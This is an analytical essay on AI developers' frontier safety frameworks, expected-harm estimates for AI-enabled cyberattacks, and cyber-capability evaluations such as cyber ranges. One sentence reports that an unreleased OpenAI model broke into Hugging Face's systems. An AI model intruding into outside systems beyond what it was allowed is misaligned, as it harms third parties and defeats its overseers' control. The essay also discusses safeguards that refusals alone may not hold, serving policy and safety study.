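Amazon's February 2025 framework is the most conventional of the other four. Its cyber threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, who uses the model to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The baseline is what public research and existing tools already offer, so it changes as they do. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, grades dangerous capabilities from low to critical and requires further review and safeguards at the top two grades. Microsoft commits to pausing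 if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk.

Meta's 2025 framework started from catastrophic scenarios. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of them, Meta rated it critical and would stop developing it. If the model gave significant uplift without going that far, Meta rated it high and would not release it. The word "uniquely" makes the critical threshold depend on what other models can already do. If a rival released an equally dangerous model a week earlier, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enabled any of the scenarios.

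xAI's framework of August 2025 has something the others mostly lack, a number. To deploy a model, xAI required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This measures a safeguard, though, and not a capability. A model could know enough to be extremely dangerous and still pass by refusing reliably, at least until someone found a way around the refusals.

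### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards to models that they had not shown to be over a threshold. Anthropic did so first, when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It had clearly ruled out that any earlier model crossed its CBRN threshold, but it could not do so for Opus 4, so it turned on ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It judged these protections unnecessary for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model it released the same day.

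OpenAI followed two months later with ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and carry out tasks. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High. By December 2025 it had extended this approach to cyber. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quotes OpenAI's plan to prepare "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of capability. Its models' scores on one set of hacking exercises had just risen from 27 to 76 percent in about three months.

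This kind of precaution shifts the burden of proof. A developer adds safeguards once it can no longer show that a model is safe, instead of waiting for proof that the model is dangerous, which may take months of laboratory trials. The safeguards therefore take effect below the written threshold, which seems right when a mistake could be irreversible. One drawback is that classifiers that screen for weapons questions sometimes block legitimate biologists.

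OpenAI applied the approach at the higher level to Astra, an unreleased model. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI isolated its test environments, monitored all of Astra's tool use, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements.

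On its face, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI instead stopped some work and continued the rest. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models, and an indefinite hold on its largest planned run. Some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reasonably reply that these controls were the specified safeguards, but the company wrote them itself, quickly, after it already had the model.

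OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work. OpenAI thus treated Critical as a level that requires more protection, and it released the model publicly less than four weeks after the first warning.

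By then, OpenAI had decided to change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to Astra and to a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI wants the new version to cover risks during training more fully, which the incident plainly justifies. Still, a company that revises its thresholds just as its models reach them will struggle to convince outsiders that the thresholds constrain it.

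### How outsiders have rated the frameworks

In the most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored low, from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an unusually demanding standard only partly explains the low marks.

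No company scored as high as 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept. The reviewers attribute the low scores to subjective words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which aren't tied to measurable conditions. They also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Anthropic's current policy partly guards against this by requiring the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

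The scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which loosened some commitments but added regular public risk reports, so the company's score of 34 percent may now be too high or too low.

METR's survey of twelve policies looks more encouraging. According to Anterola and colleagues, it found that nine have conditions for halting deployment, eight have conditions for halting development, and all twelve have some accountability mechanism. But METR checked whether each policy contained these elements, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how firmly the policies bound the companies. Many clauses on pausing use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

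### The case for judgment

Anthropic has tried fixed numbers and dropped most of them. Its 2023 policy required tests every three months, a set budget for elicitation, and a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model six times larger in scale could cross a threshold. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation. It also reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It did not think anyone could yet predict the right buffer with confidence.

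The October 2024 version replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It later concluded that fixed lists of safeguards were also "overly rigid".

A numerical threshold can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which is not a misuse threshold, refers to a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The company had to clarify in April 2026 what was doubling, and in July it revised the threshold again to deal with cases where AI sped up research but overall progress stayed flat.

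This is a good argument against fixing the tests, because a pass mark on hacking exercises that looked demanding in August 2025 would have been nearly useless by that November. It is a weaker argument against fixing the amount of risk a company will accept. A developer could replace its tests every month and still commit to, say, no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. Its estimates would be rough, but outsiders could see when it changed the limit.

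In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental principle and accuses Anthropic of breaking promises on which people had based important decisions. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge whether each company's argument is adequate. Its own policy requires a full outside review in two cases, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing either of the weapons thresholds does not trigger a full outside review.

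## From capability to expected harm

Developers mostly rely on judgment to estimate how much damage a model's release would do, which a cyber-range score doesn't measure. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate the damage instead, so that outsiders could check the inputs and compare companies that word their thresholds differently.

They built on three earlier papers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended expected harm as the unit for misuse thresholds, with estimates guiding where developers set their capability thresholds, not directly deciding releases. Murray and colleagues (2025) laid out the steps for making such estimates, from choosing attack scenarios and estimating the harm without AI to adding up the uplift. Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of modeling to cyberattacks. For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms,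 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, read one another's reasons and revise.

### Attempts, success and harm

In symbols, the expected harm from one kind of attack is N × P × h, for attempts per year, chance of success and average harm per success. To get the harm that AI adds, the authors sum the difference it makes over all the attack pathways, which are combinations of a type of attacker and a method, and multiply by the exposure factor s:

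Added harm = s × Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

Values marked 1 are with AI, and those marked 0 are without it. A model that writes convincing scam emails in forty languages mostly raises N, while one that helps intruders avoid mistakes raises P. Because the terms multiply, a model that raised all three by half would more than triple expected harm.

P usually needs a calculation of its own, since most serious attacks have several stages and fail if any one of them fails. In an invented four-stage attack, a gang has a 50 percent chance of getting into a network, then a 40 percent chance of gaining an administrator's powers, a 50 percent chance of reaching the important machines, and an 80 percent chance of doing damage before anyone cuts it off. Multiplying these gives an 8 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds. If the imaginary model Heron doubles the second figure to 80 percent, the overall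 chance doubles to 16 percent. But if the gang had only a 1 percent chance at the last stage, its overall chance could not exceed 1 percent, however much Heron helped with the first three.

Each percentage has to be the chance that a stage succeeds given that the earlier stages did. A stage with alternative routes needs a different calculation, because the attacker fails there only if every route fails. With two independent routes that work 30 and 20 percent of the time, the chance of getting through is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent. An analyst who overlooked the second route would put it at only 30 percent.

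### A worked estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that had completed a cyber range in six of ten attempts. They took their baseline of $500 billion a year in worldwide cyber harm without AI from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti. That study reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures on security spending. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report theirs.

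The next step was to divide the $500 billion among ten pathways and estimate how many extra attacks the model would cause through each if anyone could use it.

| Pathway | Harm without AI, per year | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
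| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large companies | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Four most advanced pathways, including infrastructure | $90 billion | 2–5% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
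| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The estimate for ransomware against large companies assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cause $4 million in harm each. That is $100 billion a year. The model adds 5,000 attempts, and 60% of them succeed, a rate taken directly from the cyber range. The added harm is 3,000 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

They then compare the $67.9 billion total with the $1 billion in California's SB 53, which is about 1.5 percent as large. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut the model's exposure to about 1.5 percent of what a public service would create.

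### Scaling by release condition

The exposure factor s is the product of four quantities a developer can control, plus any leakage around the controls. The quantities are the share of would-be attackers who can get access, how much of the model's ability they can still use, how fast they can work, and how often monitoring misses them. If controls halved each of the four and nothing leaked, exposure would fall to about 6 percent, which is still four times too high.

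Anterola and colleagues set s at 2 for downloadable weights, which doubles the added harm to about $136 billion. The added harm is $39 billion for a public service with safety filters, about $0.3 billion for a service open only to vetted customers, and almost nothing for internal use. For vetted access, s ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

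The estimates for filtered and vetted access differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but neither is based on measurements. The paper calls both estimates targets for an audit, which would have to find out how many false identities get through, how often users bypass the refusals, and how easily criminals can take over a legitimate account. A developer could measure much of this, but outsiders mostly cannot.

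### Problems with the estimate

Nearly every number in the table is the authors' own estimate, and they chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. The figures for the two most destructive pathways seem far too high. They imply that, without any help from AI, about seven attacks a year succeed and do an average of $3 billion or more in damage.

The finding about public release would hold even if the estimates were far off, though. At the central baseline, the number of extra attempts would have to fall by a factor of 68 to bring the added harm down to $1 billion. At the low end of the confidence interval, it would still have to fall by a factor of nearly 14. The 1.5 percent figure is much less stable, ranging from about 0.7 to 7 percent across the same interval.

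A bigger problem is that the test score hardly affects the result. The range score affects only the two pathways against large companies, which account for $18 billion. A model that never completed the range would still add about $50 billion, mostly through phishing, fraud and common malware, and would have to stay below 2 percent of public exposure instead of 1.5 percent. The baseline also excludes all AI, so that $50 billion includes harm that earlier models could already enable. Compared with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same month that completed the range twice in ten attempts, Mythos Preview adds $12 billion. The estimated harm from one more release is therefore much smaller, though still well above $1 billion.

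The estimate may also be too low, because it counts only extra attacks and assumes that existing criminals would gain nothing from using the model. If the higher success rates in the table's first six rows also applied to their attacks, the total would rise by about $96 billion, to $164 billion. On the other hand, when Anterola and colleagues multiply the success rates for each stage of an attack on a large company, they get 8.4 percent, not the 60 percent from the range. They do not resolve this conflict. Neither figure comes from real attacks, and 8.4 percent is well below the 50 percent they assume for attackers without AI.

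The $67.9 billion estimate is only loosely comparable to SB 53's $1 billion threshold, as the paper acknowledges. The threshold applies to a single incident, while the estimate is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes, such as phishing attacks that cost about $10,000 each. Only two of the ten pathways have an average loss above $1 billion. On the table's assumptions, public release would add one successful attack of those two kinds about every 380 years. It would also add a major supply-chain attack about every three years, with an average loss of $500 million, and some of those could exceed $1 billion. The model might therefore do enormous harm in total while rarely causing a single incident that California would count as catastrophic.

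The calculation also sets the benefit defenders get from the model at zero. If better defenses prevented half the added harm from phishing, fraud, malware and ransomware against smaller firms, the total would fall to $43 billion, or to about $18 billion if they prevented all of it. Attackers would adapt as well, and a gang using software to attack day and night could increase its attempts by far more than 10 or 20 percent. The formula can include both effects, but nobody has good numbers for them.

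### Recorded and exploited software flaws

Public records of software flaws offer a rough check on whether AI's capabilities are leading to attacks. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by November 13, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of the new ones with AI's help, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). Yet the share of flaws with evidence that attackers have exploited them has stayed near 1.4 percent.

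Attackers are exploiting many more flaws, even though the share they exploit has held steady, because the total number of flaws is growing fast. By mid-November 2026, the number exploited had reached 1,363, already 54 percent more than the 884 that VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) reports for all of 2025. Google's much smaller count, which Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

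Much of the increase seems to have come after June. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10 percent more than in the previous six months, while recorded flaws rose 45 percent. If the company's November figure uses the same method, its catalog gained nearly 870 more exploited flaws in the next four and a half months. In the report, VulnCheck called AI's impact "real but modest" but warned that exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years. Attackers were already moving faster in the first half, when the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell to 80 days, from 120 in 2025.

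The ratio of exploited to recorded flaws is a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, keeps the two counts separate because more organizations can now file official records, which raises the number of recorded flaws even if attackers do nothing different. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, attributes some of the growth to organizations clearing backlogs. The ratio also depends on which flaws are counted. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* counts 422 exploited flaws for 2025, less than half of 884, because it includes only flaws published that year.

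Flaws that AI finds do not seem unusually dangerous so far. VulnCheck linked 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

These records cannot confirm or refute the $67.9 billion estimate. Attackers might use one flaw against one company or ten thousand, and a phishing email often needs no software flaw. An extra $67.9 billion would also raise worldwide cyber harm by only 14 percent, which would be hard to notice when the baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten.

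### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but leave the numbers out. In cyber, analysts can correct their estimates against breach reports. Experts can also estimate each stage for biological weapons, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to show whether those estimates are right. The number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed a full attack of the kind that developers fear, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

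Biology also lacks a test like the cyber range. The paper reports finding no biology test that covers the whole process, still challenges the best models, and has independent validation. Existing tests concentrate on knowledge and planning, where some scores are near the maximum. Limited laboratory skill and access to materials may keep the overall chance of success low, as the 1 percent stage did in the invented attack, though automation could weaken those barriers. A higher score on a knowledge test might therefore mean a large increase in danger or almost no increase.

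The paper sketches a threshold that could be used if experts supplied the missing estimates. A model would cross it if simulations based on those estimates showed that it multiplied the overall chance of success by some preset amount, such as two, with the gains concentrated in the hardest stages. This threshold would measure uplift rather than expected harm, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds far fewer expected deaths than doubling a one-in-a-thousand chance. It is also designed for mass-casualty attacks, so it could miss smaller ones that would still exceed SB 53's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

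### The case for and against numerical risk limits

Suppose Heron's developer promised that the model would add no more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. This numerical risk limit would have some clear advantages over a capability threshold. It would put a figure on "severe" in Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, so an auditor who disagreed with the developer could dispute a particular input to the harm estimate instead of the meaning of "severe". It could also cover small gains spread over many weak hackers, which OpenAI's High threshold might miss.

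Developers have mostly preferred capability thresholds. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk limits measure the danger more directly, but argues that they are hard to apply reliably because future risks are complex and uncertain. The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because risk limits would bind them. Their concern is still reasonable, since a careful attempt to calculate the risk starts from a baseline that could be five times too high.

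*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores". One risk can involve many interacting scenarios, and a single figure can hide the differences between them as well as the uncertainty. A company that wants to release a model could also halve its guess about how many criminals pass its identity checks, and few outsiders would have the data to dispute it.

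Limits for individual models also allow total risk to grow, since ten developers could each add $900 million of expected harm a year and all comply. Someone would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, which would be as much a political decision as a technical one. Regulators would also have to decide whether to subtract the benefits to defenders from the expected harm. If they did not, a limit could block a model that prevents more harm than it causes.

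Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that would require stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on the range is distinguishable from zero within a fixed computing budget. Under their statistical rule, a single completion would be enough. Because this threshold is based on capability rather than the dollar estimate, it would stand even if the $67.9 billion figure were badly wrong.

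A risk limit could still be useful as a trigger for outside review. A developer could publish a range for each input and submit to a review whenever the upper end of the total exceeded the limit. These cyber estimates are so uncertain that this would probably require a review for every public release of a leading model. The reviewers could then concentrate on the exposure factor, which determines the result and which the developer has the data to measure.

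## Testing for dangerous cyber capability

Cyber capability is easier to test than most dangerous abilities because a computer can usually check the result, such as whether the model has opened a protected database. The tests differ in how much of a real attack they include, from written questions to whole simulated networks. A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Several of the cheaper cyber tests were saturated by the middle of 2026.

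### Questions, puzzles and known flaws

The easiest test to run is to ask a model questions about hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, started with such questions in 2023 and built harder tests as models improved, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Answers show what a model knows but not whether it can use the knowledge. Questions have nearly disappeared from comparisons of leading models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and in the one most like a quiz, models turn plain English into computer commands.

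In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time. The top score on Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from professional-level competitions, is about 93 percent, so Anterola and colleagues left it out of their proposed cyber threshold. Each puzzle tests a few skills in isolation, and the solver, unlike someone attacking a real company, knows from the start that there is a way in.

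AISI also uses such tasks to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Without the cap, the leading models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a length. The cap keeps the test usable for comparisons, but the results understate what the models can do.

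Other tests use known flaws in real software. CyberGym has 1,507 of them. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to write something that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. This is closer to real work than a puzzle is, because nobody planted the flaws, but the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Anterola and colleagues treat CyberGym as unsaturated, with a top score of about 20 percent. That figure comes from a 2025 paper and is badly out of date. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 74 percent, and says Mythos Preview has essentially saturated the test.

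ExploitBench is more demanding because it scores how much control a model can gain from each of 41 known flaws in a browser component. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model whose Critical rating delayed its release, scored 100 percent. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data included some of the answers, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Such tests can still distinguish between current models, but only if testers keep adding new flaws.

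### Finding flaws nobody has reported

A model that can find new software flaws can threaten even victims who have installed every available patch. This ability is hard to test because testers don't know in advance which flaws there are to find. If a model finds nothing, the model may be weak or the software may be sound.

Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, avoids part of this problem by setting goals instead of questions. Its FrontierCyber suite gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaw, and an objective that a computer can verify. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study done with OpenAI, Astra met 86 of 226 objectives and GPT-5.6 Sol met 34. Neither model met any objective in the top difficulty grade, so the suite can still measure improvement.

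The difficulty grades look unreliable. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Irregular assigned the grades by predicting difficulty, and human experts' predictions evidently don't always match what is hard for a model. A model's total score is therefore more informative than any claim that it has reached a particular grade.

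Field results are even harder to interpret. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted the model to selected organizations under Project Glasswing, which gave them up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws in their own software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws reported across 21 notable organizations and found that the number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The organizations were also searching much harder, so the increase doesn't prove that the model is much better at finding flaws. An older model with the same budget might have found many of them.

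curl, a heavily audited code library, allowed a fairer comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. However, this was a severe test, on a single library that many others had already checked thoroughly. Other partners were more impressed, and Mozilla rated the model as good as elite security researchers.

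### The 32-step corporate network

Besides finding a flaw, an intruder has to move from one machine to the next, recover from mistakes and recognize what is worth taking. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do all of this in sequence.

The best-documented range is AISI's "The Last Ones", which Folkerts and colleagues describe in a 2026 paper. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts inside the network with no passwords and has to reach a protected database without human help. AISI divides the route into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

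Testers record the average number of steps a model completes, which shows progress even among models that never finish, and how often it carries out the whole attack. Most models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Performance was still rising when models reached that limit, so a model that never finishes might do so with a larger budget. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary of the results, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent.

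| Model | Released | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Internal | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | April 2026 | — | 6 of 10 |

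The rows are not perfectly comparable. GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex each had the full budget in only five runs. OpenAI reported two completions for GPT-5.5, but AISI later reported three.

The two results for Mythos Preview come from different versions of the model. AISI's first report, in April, covered an early internal version. The version that finished six times was stronger and, according to Epoch AI, was the one Anthropic had given to its Glasswing partners. It also completed AISI's second range, which simulates industrial controls, in three of ten attempts. For about a month, the published result understated the capability of the model that companies were using. A threshold tied to a model's name would not account for this kind of change, so testers need to identify the exact version and repeat the test when it changes.

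The range is an easy target in several respects. Its builders planted a route to the database. It has no security staff responding to the intrusion and lacks the usual defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it network access. Even that capability was new. The International AI Safety Report, published earlier in 2026, had said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, according to TechInformed.

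### A change of regime or a point on a trend

Anterola and colleagues see the first completions as a break from the earlier pattern, because no model released before 2026 had managed one. Epoch AI's combined index also shows a jump, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). The benchmarks behind the index mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws, so they are stronger evidence of a jump in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

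The table can also be read as steady progress. The average number of steps completed rose from 11 to 16 to 22 over about five months, and full completions were bound to appear suddenly at some point. Suppose the model had one try at each of the 32 steps and the same chance of success each time. It would finish the whole range about 3 percent of the time with a 90 percent chance per step, 19 percent of the time with a 95 percent chance, and more than half the time with a 98 percent chance. Real attempts don't fit these assumptions exactly, but small gains in reliability at each step still greatly increase the chance of finishing a long chain.

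GPT-5.5 seemed to support this second reading. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, the rival model had nearly matched its first published score. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Epoch AI thinks such comparisons made the models look closer than they were, because some used the early version of Mythos Preview and others used nearly saturated tests. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

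The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. If Mythos Preview was seven months early, the old trend would have reached the same level around November 2026. Defenders lost about half a year of preparation, which is serious, but anyone who trusted the trend could not have expected much more time than that. Results from the autumn suggest that the pace did not slow after April.

### A network with no planted way in

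AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and the builders did not deliberately leave a route through it. AISI expected it to resist attack for some time.

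Two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median as 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

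*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) gives the fullest account of the qualifications to these results. AISI ran the models without the cyber safeguards that apply to public users. A setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the test measured their ability to move through a network better than their ability to break into one. The next version will measure the two separately. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer possible openings but also less to search. It had automated security controls but, again, nobody monitoring it. AISI still considers the result a lower bound on the models' capability.

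The December 1 report covers only OpenAI's models, so it has no figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model of this type. Results for other Anthropic models come from easier or different tests. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attack scenarios, Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29 percent and its June successor, Mythos 5, at 37 percent. Irregular reports a much higher score on the benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, 59 percent, but Astra came out about three months after Mythos 5.

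Whether Zero Energy counts as a hardened target affects both AISI's scoring and OpenAI's Critical rating, because a new kind of attack on such a target is one of OpenAI's two routes to that rating. AISI considers its results to support a Critical rating. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". These conclusions can both be true, because a network can follow good practice in most respects and still be far easier to attack than one that a bank or an intelligence agency defends around the clock.

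OpenAI's other route to Critical requires exploits for "many" critical systems, but the examples it published in September covered only two, a browser and an operating system. Both are impressive targets, but Irregular's own browser exploit worked with an important protection switched off. Zero Energy therefore provides better evidence for the rating than OpenAI had published when it made the decision. The NCSC responded to the result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

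### A ladder of tripwires

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold of one full completion of the 32-step range. This threshold is the lowest of three levels. The middle level is for models that discover flaws on their own, and the highest is for models that independently carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. Each level is meant to start where models gain a new kind of ability, so that safeguards can increase in stages.

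The proposal uses a yes-or-no test for the bottom rung because a company would find it harder to dispute than a pass rate such as 5 percent, which somebody would have to justify. The test also suits the small number of runs. Two completions in ten attempts show that a model can finish the task, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent, so establishing how often it finishes would take many more runs. To keep companies from choosing favorable conditions, the proposal fixes the token budget, the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance.

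This rule would have treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike in April 2026, when their policies differed. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and started a program for vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same range, but Anthropic had dropped its cyber category, so it restricted access only by choice.

By December the lowest threshold no longer distinguished the leading models, though it could still serve as a minimum. Open-weight models have probably passed it too. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that matches Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and it thinks the gap has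 broadly held. Testing closed models against a threshold therefore also gives governments some warning of when the same ability will be available without lasting safeguards.

The middle rung needs a different test. Anterola and colleagues suggest CyberGym, but it is close to saturated and, more importantly, it gives the model a description of the flaw, so it tests whether the model can exploit a flaw rather than find one. A suite like FrontierCyber would fit better, although its targets change as companies repair them, so it is hard to keep a threshold consistent from year to year. Judging by real discoveries, models have already reached this rung. The paper cites TitanCA, a system of cooperating AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

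Zero Energy is the obvious candidate for the top rung, but two models have beaten it. If a regulator adopted the ladder today, leading models would already be at or near the top, and no harder test is ready. The US government's classified cyber benchmark may include harder tests, but outsiders can't tell.

### What defenders would change

None of the ranges described so far includes human defenders. A real security team can notice an intrusion, disconnect a machine and change credentials while the attacker is still working. An attacker whose activity is easy to detect may do well on a range but fail within minutes against such a team.

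Two results hint at how much active defenders matter. On the evasion tasks among Irregular's shorter tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, even though Astra was well ahead at exploiting flaws. Evasion, the skill that active defenders would test most, has therefore improved least. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that an automated defender, which changed the network's settings during an attack, cut attackers' success rates to between 0 and 55 percent. The company is promoting its own defensive software, and the wide range mostly shows that the result depends on the network.

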